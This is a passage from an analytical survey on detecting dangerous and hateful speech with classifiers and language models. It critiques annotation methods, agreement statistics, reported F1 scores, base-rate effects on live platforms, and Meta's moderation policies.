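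To work out a codebook, they picked out 4,076 of these tweets that contained "dangerous" words. They started with examples from the Project's guide, such as "cockroaches", and added similar words by computer. The final list includes "rinse", "beef" and "use", so it would have been a poor way to choose tweets for annotation, and they didn't use it for that.

They trained a language model on 64 labelled tweets, half of them violence-provoking, and ran it over the whole collection. They then drew 1,000 tweets at random from those it scored 0.9 or higher. This method can find tweets with no dangerous keyword, but it favours tweets that resemble the original 64.

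The annotators were 120 people in the United States and Canada who identified as Asian. Each read the codebook, had to answer five practice examples correctly, and then labelled 25 of the 1,000 tweets, so that every tweet had three annotators. A tweet was labelled violence-provoking if at least two annotators called it that. Only 246 tweets met this threshold, although the selection model had been confident about all 1,000. By the same rule, 954 were labelled hateful.

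Asian annotators are well placed to recognise slurs, coded insults and old accusations aimed at Asians. But Benesch's definition depends on the reaction of a message's audience, not its targets, and being a target doesn't obviously make someone good at predicting how a hostile stranger will react. Umati's monitors were closer to the audience because they read messages in their own communities' languages.

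### The posts that disappeared

To avoid ambiguity, the researchers counted a tweet as a negative example only if none of its three annotators had called it violence-provoking. The negatives comprised 173 hateful tweets and 44 that were not hateful. With the 246 positives, there were 463 tweets in total.

The other 537 or so must have had exactly one vote. More than half of the labelled tweets were therefore too contested to serve as either kind of example, and the classifier was neither trained nor tested on them. The rule is also lopsided, because it kept tweets with two votes and one dissent but dropped tweets with one vote.

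These counts are hard to square with the reported kappa of 0.66. Three annotators form three pairs, and when one says yes and the other two say no, only one pair agrees. Suppose the annotators were unanimous about every tweet except the 537. Pairs would then agree 64% of the time:

(463 + 537 / 3) / 1,000 ≈ 0.64

In that case 42.5% of all votes would be "yes", which makes agreement by chance about 51%. Kappa would be

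(0.64 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.27

and any further disagreement would make it lower. One possible explanation is that the researchers calculated kappa after removing the contested tweets. On the remaining 463, a kappa of about 0.66 is what one would get if roughly half of the positives were unanimous. If so, the figure describes agreement on tweets that the researchers had kept because annotators mostly agreed about them.

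Removing the contested tweets probably raised the classifier's score too. The best model, RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, reached a macro F1 of 0.69. Judging from the published averages, it found about half of the violence-provoking tweets, and more than half of the tweets it flagged were false alarms. Its accuracy was 86.9%, but always answering "no" would have been right 89.2% of the time.

A moderator also has to judge the tweets that people would argue about. Including these contested tweets in proportion would add about 107 to the test set, all of them negatives by majority vote. If the classifier flagged half of them, its precision would fall from a little over 40% to a little over 20%. Half is only a guess, but these tweets would presumably be harder to classify than the clear negatives already in the test set.

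### Hateful or violence-provoking?

The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.89 on hate speech, and Verma and colleagues conclude that violence-provoking speech is much harder to detect. It probably is harder, but the two tests were not equally difficult, because the hate speech classifier had more positive examples. It had 954, a third of its data, compared with 246, about a ninth, for violence-provoking speech.

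The negative examples mattered even more. In both tests, most of them came from an older collection of neutral tweets and tweets opposing anti-Asian hate. For the hate speech classifier, the new data added only 44 negatives. The violence classifier also had to separate its positives from 173 tweets that were hateful but not violence-provoking, which was the main difficulty. Violence-provoking tweets and merely hateful ones used swear words and emotional language at about the same rate. A three-way classifier with a separate class for hateful tweets mostly confused the two harmful classes with each other.

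Verma and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' poor handling of how words combine. Annotators had labelled one tweet violence-provoking because it called Asians brutal eaters of dogs, which made the community seem cruel and uncivilised. They had labelled another tweet, which called Asians disgusting and mocked their eyes, as hateful only. The classifier labelled the first tweet hateful only and the second violence-provoking.

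A person could easily do the same. Besides open calls for violence, the codebook lists six indirect signs:

- dehumanization
- blaming the whole group for what some members did
- presenting the group as a serious threat
- predicting that violence is inevitable
- praising violence as a virtue
- promising future benefits from it

The tweet about dogs suggests that a single sign could be enough, which goes against the Dangerous Speech Project's warning about hallmarks. Dehumanizing people is hard to distinguish from merely calling them disgusting. Some of the annotators' other choices are also puzzling. One tweet claimed that the virus was "designed to kill anyone in the world" who wasn't Chinese. This looks like a clear case of presenting a group as a mortal threat, but none of the tweet's three annotators voted for violence-provoking.

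Part of the difficulty was in the labels, because the annotators had no consistent way of dividing the two classes. A better language model could learn how words combine and still do badly on this test.

Relabelling the tweets would help, but some may no longer be recoverable. The CLAWS Lab, which published the dataset, follows Twitter's rules by sharing tweet IDs and labels instead of the text. Anyone who wants to read a tweet has to retrieve it from the platform, if it is still there.

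### When local knowledge settles a label

Local knowledge raises agreement among annotators when a question has a factual answer that outsiders don't know. There is a factual answer to what "aboki" means in Kano or Lagos, and usually to which group a coded insult refers to. This is probably why the XtremeSpeech fact-checkers agreed much more on targets than on danger.

It also helps if annotators can decide on a label from the text alone. Like the second fact-checkers in XtremeSpeech, the GENDIS annotators saw only the comments. Their agreement on the final labels was still 0.77 in India and 0.72 in Kenya, but only 0.47 in Nigeria, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. The Nigerian annotators all knew phrases such as "man must hustle", and two or more would often agree that such a phrase was about gender, but not on whether it described men, praised them or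 told them how to behave.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found even less agreement within communities. They asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about tweets containing slurs that some members of their own groups have reclaimed. Alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The study had only 21 annotators, and the researchers deliberately didn't train them. Common guidelines might have produced higher figures, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the annotators shared a view.

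Knowing a country well helps annotators predict how an audience will react to a post, but they still need a cut-off for calling it dangerous. Annotators tend to disagree more about posts near such cut-offs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a widely used dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts labelled offensive, the middle category, and 36% of those labelled normal.

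High agreement figures also need careful interpretation. Muhammad and colleagues had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral, and reported kappas from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. They used a version of kappa that assumes annotators guessing at random would pick every label equally often, so it doesn't fall when one label is rare. For example, when two annotators each mark only one post in ten as dangerous, an ordinary kappa of 0.44 corresponds to 0.80 on this version.

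AfriHate has no label for dangerous speech. Among the newer datasets, the one in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) comes closest to having one. Its 36 annotators with local knowledge, three for each combination of language and country, labelled tweets under Twitter's rules. Two annotators then sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent. If the two disagree, there is no majority, and someone has to decide how to handle the tweet.

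Muhammad et al. and Koch et al. both publish each annotator's label alongside the final one. This could matter a good deal for dangerous speech, because when only one of three annotators votes "dangerous", that person may be oversensitive or may be the only one who recognised the coded language. With the individual labels, researchers can go back to these cases and investigate which it was.

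## Training classifiers and prompting language models

A team with a few thousand labelled posts can fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further until its answers resemble the annotators' labels. The model learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Without labelled posts, a team can prompt a large language model with a written definition of dangerous speech and ask whether each post fits. The answers then depend on the wording of the definition and on the model's earlier training.

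### How the two methods work

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has a general command of language, such as BERT or one of Meta's Llama models. For each post, the model gives every label a probability. The training software compares this with the annotator's choice and calculates a loss, usually

loss = −ln(probability given to the annotator's label)

If an annotator labels a post dangerous and the model gives that label a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. The software then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, which falls to about 0.5 once the probability reaches 0.6. Over thousands of posts, the model comes to rely on any feature that tends to occur with a label, whether a call to kill or the spelling habits of one forum. Training uses only the labels that people chose with the definition in mind, not the definition itself.

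To prompt a language model, the user sends it a definition of dangerous speech, the post and a request for a label, either with a few labelled examples ("few-shot") or with none ("zero-shot"). This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a team can revise its definition and relabel every post the same day without retraining. Apart from any examples in the prompt, the team needs labelled posts only for testing.

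The definition then has to settle cases that annotators would have settled among themselves. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) includes a long prompt for labelling abusive text. The prompt limits the "threat" label to text that expresses, warns of or explicitly advocates violence or other serious retaliation, and excludes statements that someone deserves to suffer. This rule is sensible for threats, but a detector of dangerous speech would need to flag such statements when they excuse violence against a group.

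With either method, the input is usually just the text of the post. A large language model's training data may well have covered who Raila Odinga was, but the words "I hate Raila" alone don't show who said them, or to whom. If the model's training ended last year, it will also lack information about last week's attack unless someone puts the news in the prompt or lets the model search for it.

### Both methods on the same Indian passages

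Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, tried both methods on the Indian part of XtremeSpeech, the collection that fact-checkers had labelled derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. After removing duplicates they had 4,933 passages. They used 3,156 for fine-tuning and 987 for testing, 297 of them dangerous. These are the F1 scores for the dangerous class:

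| Model | Prompted without examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.49 | Not tested |

The prompted models did very badly. A program that called every passage dangerous would have an F1 of 0.46 on this class. GPT-4o scored barely higher than that, and all four Llama models scored lower. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current one would probably do better.

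Even a model that understood every passage perfectly would often disagree with the fact-checkers if it applied Mahajan and Rangaswamy's description of dangerous speech, which is speech that could lead to physical harm or violence. The fact-checkers were instructed to apply five conditions, including one about the speaker's influence, and to count ostracism and deportation as harm.

The smallest Llama, which has about one billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 3,156 passages. Mahajan and Rangaswamy credit fine-tuning with giving the models cultural context, but it is unlikely to have given a model this small more information about Indian politics than GPT-4o has. It more likely fitted the model to the way these particular fact-checkers collected and labelled their material.

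The mixing of Hindi and English is one possible clue to the dangerous label. In Udupa and colleagues' figures, 71% of mixed passages were labeled dangerous, compared with 12% of the rest. If those shares hold for the whole Indian collection, a rule that flags every mixed passage and nothing else would find about 915 of the 1,361 dangerous passages, with about 375 false alarms. It would ignore what the passages meant, yet its F1 would be 0.69, well above GPT-4o's.

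The fine-tuned models scored higher than that, so they must have used other information too. A better test would be to train the models on some fact-checkers' passages and test them on another's. The scores of 0.76 to 0.83 are hard to interpret because a second Indian fact-checker agreed with the first on only 5% of dangerous passages.

The fine-tuned models also tended to make the same mistakes, so combining the four Llama models did not improve results. They were weakest on exclusionary speech, where the best F1 was 0.56. If models of very different sizes fail on the same passages, the labels may be inconsistent, and it would be worth having several people reread those passages.

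A prompted model did better when asked to justify its answer before choosing a label, but fine-tuned models did worse when trained on justifications as well as labels. Mahajan and Rangaswamy also report better results than the classifiers Maronikolakis and colleagues trained on the same collection. But for dangerous speech, they compare their F1 of 0.83 with an older figure of 0.74 that appears to be recall, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

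### Does a longer definition help?

A test of prompting is fairer when annotators and models use the same definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Annotators had labelled 1,953 of the tweets antisemitic using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, and the prompts included the same definition.

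When given only IHRA's definition, most models did about as well as when they were simply asked whether a tweet was antisemitic, or slightly worse. Adding IHRA's list of examples helped most of them, but not Llama 3.1 8B or one of the Mistral models. When the researchers asked each model to define antisemitism, these two were among the three that didn't mention IHRA, which suggests that its definition appeared less often in their training data. Benesch's definition of dangerous speech is less widely quoted than IHRA's, so a team that plans to use it should check how its model already defines the term.

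The models did better with a prompt that took them through an annotator's reasoning. The steps included looking for sarcasm, quotation and news reporting, deciding whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it, and judging the writer's overall attitude to Jews. With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.57 when it had only the definition and examples. Most models may have done better without the step of comparing the tweet with the definition.

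Fine-tuning does not always give better results. On an earlier version of the dataset, the same Llama model scored 0.73, while a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for antisemitism scored 0.70. But the GPT-3.5 model was older and was trained on tweets from a different dataset, so unlike Mahajan and Rangaswamy's models, it could not have learned the test annotators' habits.

In many of the remaining errors, the models misread the tweet. They labelled tweets antisemitic for quoting an antisemitic remark or reporting one as news. Some models flagged a misspelling of "likes" that happened to produce a slur, and others flagged the name Kiké. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave no usable answer for about 15% of tweets, averaged over five versions of the prompt. A monitoring team would need a plan for posts that get no usable answer, especially if a model refuses to answer about the most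 violent ones.

### Breaking the definition into slots

A prompt can also replace one broad question with several narrow ones. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to turn broad concepts, including hate-based rhetoric, into sentence patterns with slots. One pattern describes text that refers to a target group and expresses hate towards it. Each slot has a list of permitted values with definitions, such as "religion" for the group or "dehumanisation" for the expression of hate.

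A pattern that draws on Benesch's work has slots for a harmful action, the protected group it targets and an agent. An annotator or a model can fill these in one at a time, and if two annotators disagree, the slots show whether they disagree about the action or the target. But the slots can also mislead, as these two sentences show:

| Sentence | Action | Target | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will burn their houses | Burning | Them | Us |
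| They are coming to kill us | Killing | Us | Them |

Both sentences make violence against "them" more likely, but in the second the target slot contains "us". A program that counted targets would record the wrong group as in danger. If "us" is a majority group that the pattern doesn't count as protected, the program might discard the sentence, even though it is an example of accusation in a mirror, one of Benesch's hallmarks of dangerous speech.

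The three slots also leave out the speaker's influence, the audience's fears, the medium and past violence. Slots for these would be easy to add, but the text of a post usually doesn't contain the information to fill them.

For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also converted an existing annotation manual into the same format. Under its instructions for calls to violence, which cite Benesch, the only meaning that counts is the one understood by "the audience most likely to react" at the time. This is closer to the definition of dangerous speech, but someone who has only the text must guess how that audience understood it.

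One expert, a co-author who wasn't involved in producing the versions, rated each version of hate-based rhetoric from 1 to 5. The manual and both o3 versions got 1 for clarity. The patterns are meant for evaluating text that AI systems write, and the paper doesn't test whether they help to find dangerous posts.

### Different models draw the line in different places

Two models with the same prompt can still give different answers. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech about 125 groups. They included general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective. The systems differed consistently in where they drew the boundary of harmful content.

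Systems differed on sentences that contain a slur but praise the group, such as "All [slur] are great people." According to an account of the research published by the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Both results are compatible with understanding the sentence, and a team that notices the difference can choose between them by writing a rule into the prompt.

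*xList-Hate* (2026) notes that prompted models have handled datasets from different regions fairly well, but likewise concludes that the models share no single, stable notion of hate speech. Changing models mid-project is therefore risky. If a monitoring group switched to a stricter model two weeks before an election, its count of dangerous posts could double even if people were posting the same things as before. Relabelling a few hundred earlier posts with the new model would reveal the problem.

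Fasching and Lelkes are also studying whether models treat hate speech differently when it contains calls to action or incitement. Those results would be more relevant to dangerous speech than the existing comparison.

### Telling the model who is speaking

In some datasets, the right label depends on facts outside the text. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) discusses a post about deploying the American military. Under its labeling rules, the post isn't violent if an ordinary user wrote it, because ordinary users don't command troops, but it could be if Donald Trump had written it. But the rules count "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the writer lives on the other side of the world.

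A classifier that receives only text must give the military post the same label whether an ordinary user or a president wrote it, so it will get one of the two cases wrong. A larger model or a better prompt cannot fix this, but adding the speaker's name might.

Information about the speaker can make a language model's answers inconsistent. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity, or implicit ones such as dialect, to English text and asked four large language models whether the text was hateful. Some answers flipped, and how often they did depended on the model's size, the kind of sign and the ethnicity.

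Some of those flips may have been justified, since a slur can mean something different when a member of the group uses it. A speaker's ethnicity can also affect how dangerous their words are. In Kenya in 2007, a Kalenjin speaker calling Kikuyus "spots" to a Kalenjin crowd was more dangerous than a Kikuyu repeating the word to complain about it. But a model might also be biased against posts from one ethnic group, and a researcher couldn't tell from the label alone whether bias had caused the flip.

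It would be safer to give the model the speaker's role and reach, which are part of Benesch's framework, and to mention ethnicity only where it matters to the conflict. The team could then swap the speaker's ethnicity in a sample of posts and read the cases where the label changed.

### An F1 of 95.9% in Indonesia

Indonesian researchers have tried to give a classifier much more of this context. *Dangerous Speech Classification on Twitter Using Multilabel Aspects and Structural Features* (2025), a paper in the journal *IEEE Access*, uses 3,254 tweets from 2019 to 2022, a polarised period after Indonesia's 2019 presidential election. Besides the text, the classifiers could use three kinds of information:

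- seven "aspects" of each tweet: social context, historical context, dehumanization, accusation in a mirror, attacks on women or children, questioning group loyalty, and threats to group integrity
- engagement with the tweet
- the user's influence, estimated from a network of users

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best, with a macro F1 of 95.9% and an accuracy of 96.3% using the text and the aspects. A neural network that combined several kinds of information reached a macro F1 of 94.8%. These scores are far higher than any others in the field, but they may not measure how well the models detect dangerous speech in raw posts.

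The paper's abstract leaves unclear whether annotators or another program supplied the aspects for the test tweets. If a program predicted them from the text, the 95.9% could be a real detection score. If annotators supplied them, people did the hardest part of the work before the classifier ran.

The source of the dangerous label is also unclear. Suppose the researchers calculated it from the aspects, giving dehumanization and accusation in a mirror 0.2 points each and labeling any tweet with at least 0.4 points dangerous. A tweet with both aspects would then always be labeled dangerous. Seven yes-or-no aspects have only 128 possible combinations, so a program given the aspects could learn the rule from a few thousand examples and score close to 100% without using the text of the tweets.

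Three undergraduate theses from the same institute, Institut Teknologi Sepuluh Nopember, used this kind of rule. For *Klasifikasi Multi-label Teks Tweet berdasarkan Aspek Dangerous Speech* (2023), Hadid labelled tweets by hand for the same seven aspects. A weighted sum of the aspects then put 1,322 tweets, or 7.25%, in the dangerous class. These theses make it plausible, but don't prove, that the later paper's label has a similar origin.

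The theses also suggest how hard it is to predict the aspects from text. Hadid's best program had an accuracy of 73.2%. *Klasifikasi Multi-Label Dangerous Speech Twitter Dengan Fine-Tuning Model Pra-Terlatih IndoBERTweet* (Robin, 2023) fine-tuned a model made for Indonesian tweets and got all seven aspects right for 82% of tweets, partly by adding training tweets that a model had labelled. *Klasifikasi Ujaran Berbahaya Menggunakan BILSTM dan Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA)* (Yonathan, 2023) used an older kind of neural network on tweets from another account and reached 49.6%.

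These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tweets and the programs differed, but they show the risk for a system that must predict the aspects itself. If a program got at least one aspect wrong in 18% of tweets, as Robin's did, and half of those tweets got the wrong final label as a result, it would mislabel 9% of all tweets. That is more than the 7% that Hadid's rule labeled dangerous.

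Yonathan's thesis also defines dangerous speech as a statement of intent to hurt someone in retaliation, much as Alshehri and colleagues do for Arabic threats. It then scores tweets on aspects that mostly come from Benesch. So theses from the same institute and year can use the label "dangerous speech" for somewhat different things.

Anyone considering the 2025 classifier most needs to know its score on text alone, or on aspects predicted by a program. The text-only score must be noticeably lower than 95.9%, since the researchers report that the aspects improved performance substantially. If the high score depends on people filling in seven aspects for every tweet, a live platform could not use the classifier that way, and a team that had those answers could apply a weighted sum instead.

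### The end of Perspective

Google's toxicity program, Perspective, closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed it, has offered it free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. After it closes, nobody will be able to check results such as its score of 0.09 for the Indian passage in XtremeSpeech that imagines what would happen "if we hit back".

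Measurements were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a well-known set of text fragments with a later version. About 10,000 fragments changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Anyone tracking a forum across that update might have mistaken the change in the model for users becoming more polite.

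Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that wasn't in its published documentation. Many of the fear speech messages that Saha and colleagues collected from WhatsApp were hundreds of words long. An alarming claim in the fourth paragraph of such a message would have had no effect on the score.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new tool on the same texts to estimate which of its scores corresponds to a given Perspective score, such as 0.8. They can't recover the scores an earlier version of Perspective would have given, and the conversion may not hold for other kinds of text. A team that needs Perspective scores for its own posts has to collect them before the service closes.

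The loss matters less for detecting dangerous speech than the number of papers suggests. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. A polite warning that the neighbours are planning a massacre can be dangerous speech, but it isn't toxic by this definition and may keep people in the discussion.

Researchers who replace Perspective with a commercial language model will have the same problem when the company updates or withdraws that model. Mahajan and Rangaswamy give reproducibility as one reason for testing Llama, since anyone can keep a copy of an open model. A team using a commercial model can at least save the exact version name, the prompt and every answer, so that others can check the analysis even if they can't repeat the labelling.

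### What better models can fix

Better models should avoid most of the reading errors that Patel and colleagues found, such as mistaking a news report for the abuse it quotes. They should also follow long instructions with several conditions more reliably. A low score from a 2024 model is therefore weak evidence that a current model would fail at the same task, and a team can easily check by running the current model on the same posts.

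Missing context is a different problem, which calls for more information. A model that can search the web might find that the speaker is a member of parliament and that three people died in the area last month. It still couldn't find out who was in a private WhatsApp group or how they reacted to the message, unless somebody in the group reported it. To see how much context matters, researchers could give experts and models the same posts with and without the speaker's name and the replies. If both the experts and the models do better with the additions, the text alone didn't give them enough information.

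Disagreement between annotators limits how high any model can score. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 posts as dangerous and agree on only 5. A model that copies one annotator perfectly has an F1 of 1.0 against that person's labels and 0.5 against the other's. The highest possible average is 0.8, which a model reaches by flagging all 15 posts that either annotator marked, scoring 0.8 against each.

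If researchers test the model against only one of the annotators, they can't see the limit that disagreement between annotators puts on its score. A fine-tuned model can learn that person's preferences and score 0.95, even if the other annotator would reject half of the posts it flags. Reporting a separate score for each annotator would reveal this, and would require no new labeling where a dataset already includes the individual labels.

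## Using a detector on a live platform, where dangerous posts are rare

A classifier can match its annotators' labels closely in testing and still be wrong about nearly every post it flags on a live platform. Test sets usually contain many dangerous posts because researchers seek them out. On a live platform, almost all posts are harmless, so even a low error rate on harmless posts produces many false alarms.

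### One classifier, two sets of posts

Suppose a classifier flags 70% of dangerous posts (its recall) and 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Its developers test it on 1,000 posts, half of them dangerous. It flags 350 of the 500 dangerous posts and 10 of the 500 harmless ones, so 97% of its flags are right and its F1 is 0.81.

They then run it on a million posts from a platform, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It flags 700 of those, plus 2% of the other 999,000, which is 19,980 posts. Only about 3% of its flags are now right, and its F1 is 0.06, although the classifier is the same. The general formula is:

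precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For half its flags to be right at the same recall, the classifier could flag no more than 0.07% of harmless posts, or about one in 1,400. A test with 500 harmless posts is too small to establish whether a classifier meets that limit. One that does would probably flag none of the 500, but one that flags harmless posts three times as often would also flag none about a third of the time.

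The developers could raise the threshold. These are invented but plausible results for the same million posts:

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 90% | 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Loose | 70% | 2% | 700 | 19,980 | 3.4% |
| Strict | 40% | 0.2% | 400 | 1,998 | 17% |
| Very strict | 15% | 0.01% | 150 | 100 | 60% |

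Going from the loose threshold to the very loose one catches 200 more dangerous posts, but someone has to read about 80,000 more posts. At the very strict threshold, most of the posts the detector flags are dangerous, but it misses 850 of the 1,000 dangerous posts.

A team can also run the classifier only on a few forums where dangerous posts are more common. If 1% of posts there are dangerous, precision at the loose threshold rises from 3% to 26%, but the team misses any dangerous posts elsewhere.

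### Hate speech in random samples of tweets

Two studies tested classifiers on random tweets instead of tweets found by keyword. Both measured hate speech, which is probably more common than dangerous speech.

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. Four annotators from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three annotators read each tweet. Of 30,000 randomly chosen tweets, 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

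The researchers trained their own classifiers on about 4,000 other tweets, which they found using keywords and a model that picked out likely examples. They scored each classifier by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A classifier that ranked posts at random would score about the base rate.

| Classifier | Tweets set aside from its own training data | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
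|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, adapted to Nigerian tweets | 83% | 89% | 34% |
| XLM-T, trained on the American HateXplain posts | 84% | 52% | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | Not tested | 60% | 3% |
| Perspective | Not tested | 60% | 4% |

The various classifiers had rated the high-scoring tweets as likely to be hateful, and half of them were. The model trained on American posts therefore did barely better than chance on them. For example, it wrongly flagged a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" because the phrase contains a word spelled like an American slur against Jews.

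The best Nigerian model's score dropped from 83% to 34% at least partly because hate is rare. A score of 34% is about 200 times what random ranking would achieve on these tweets, so the model was still good at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. But it had far more harmless tweets to make mistakes on, as it would in practice.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, extended the test to eight languages and the Twitter communities of four mainly English-speaking countries. They took all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 at random for each language and each country, or 240,000 in total. Three annotators labelled every tweet after practising together until their agreement reached 0.7.

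On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The share was 1.7% in India, 0.3% in Nigeria and 0.2% in Kenya, where the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. The Nigerian figure is about double the one in NaijaHate, probably because the days, annotators and instructions differed. A base rate measured once is therefore only a rough estimate of the next month's rate.

Across all the models and places, average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test particular skills. The best model for each language or country mostly scored above 9.4%. These scores ranged from 6.5% for Turkish and 9.1% for Kenya to 43% for India.

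On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model rated most hateful in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Other false alarms quoted hate speech, such as a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The models tended to miss hate about politics and gender. Political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample but is uncommon in academic datasets. Models did better where the datasets covered the groups most often attacked in that place (a correlation of 0.76 over the 12 samples). The amount of labelled data made no clear difference.

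A classifier trained for Nigeria scored 31% on HateDay's Nigerian sample, close to its result in the earlier study and well above Perspective's 9%. This is good evidence that local training data helps on real posts, though the annotators in the two studies used partly the same definition.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should raise fewer false alarms. A user still needs to know the false positive rate on ordinary posts, which a score on an academic dataset doesn't provide.

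### From hate speech to dangerous speech

Neither study shows how common dangerous speech is. Some dangerous posts contain no hate, so the prevalence of hate speech isn't a strict upper limit on the prevalence of dangerous speech.

If dangerous tweets were a tenth as common as hateful ones are in NaijaHate, about one tweet in 6,000 would be dangerous. For the classifier with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate, about one flag in 180 would then be correct. Testing it would also be expensive, because annotators would have to read around 600,000 randomly sampled tweets to find 100 dangerous ones.

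Precision measured on an average day may also differ from precision on the days that matter most. In Kenya, the number of hateful statements Umati recorded peaked around the vote count and the court case. Precision would rise in such a period if dangerous posts became more common and the false positive rate stayed the same. But angry, harmless posts about the same events could raise the false positive rate.

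### Reviewing posts and removing them

If moderators read the flagged posts, they can start with the highest scores and continue until they run out of time. The classifier then only has to rank posts well. In NaijaHate, moderators who read the top-scoring 1% of tweets would find 60% of the hateful ones. There were about 920,000 Nigerian tweets a day in 2023, so moderators would have to read about 9,200 a day, and roughly one in ten of those would be hateful.

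Reading the top 10% would raise the share of hateful tweets found to 76%, but only about one in 350 of the extra tweets would be hateful. The sample had just 49 hateful tweets, so the 60% could easily have been 46% or 74%.

The HateDay results are less encouraging. In most places, the top 1% of tweets contained only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones. Finding more than 80% would mean reading at least a tenth of each day's tweets, which is 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. A team looking for dangerous speech could review posts from influential speakers first.

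Automatic removal needs much higher precision. At the loose threshold in the worked example, a platform would delete about 29 harmless posts for every dangerous one. No model in either Twitter study exceeded 50% on both precision and recall at any threshold, and both teams advise against using such models to remove posts automatically. Platforms may do better because they have private models, user histories and user reports.

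### Meta's rules and its retreat from automatic detection

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has over 15,000 human reviewers as well as automatic systems. Its *Violence and incitement* policy bans threats of violence that could kill, including statements of intent ("I will kill you"), calls to action ("Burn their houses") and expressions of hope. The policy generally allows people to wish death on terrorists, and to repeat a threat in order to condemn it.

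For coded threats, reviewers need both a sign of a threat in the statement, such as a reference to past violence, and evidence from the context, such as confirmation from local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence. Benesch judges messages in a similar way, but a classifier given only the text can't supply the contextual evidence. Someone who spreads a rumour that the neighbours are about to attack the market isn't making a threat, so this policy doesn't seem to cover the rumour, although another of Meta's rules might.

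In January 2025, Meta announced that it would search less actively for violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company's systems would keep looking for illegal and high-severity content but rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026), violence and incitement was one of three areas in which Meta reduced automatic enforcement.

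Relying on reports is a particular problem for dangerous speech. Unlike people frightened by a threat against them, members of a Facebook group who fear their neighbours have little reason to report a post that increases that fear, and the neighbours may never see it.

Meta's latest figures on the accuracy of its removals could hide many mistakes in removing incitement, because they are averages across all its policies and probably consist mostly of spam. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers January to June, gives the share of removals that were correct as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives 730 million spam removals on Facebook for the end of 2024, and 3.4 million removals for hateful content in early 2025. If 10 million of 300 million removals were for incitement,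 and the share of those that were correct fell from 90% to 50%, the overall figure would fall by only about 1.3 percentage points.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both can be true because removals are a small share of all content. An error rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion posts.

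### Why removals do not measure prevalence

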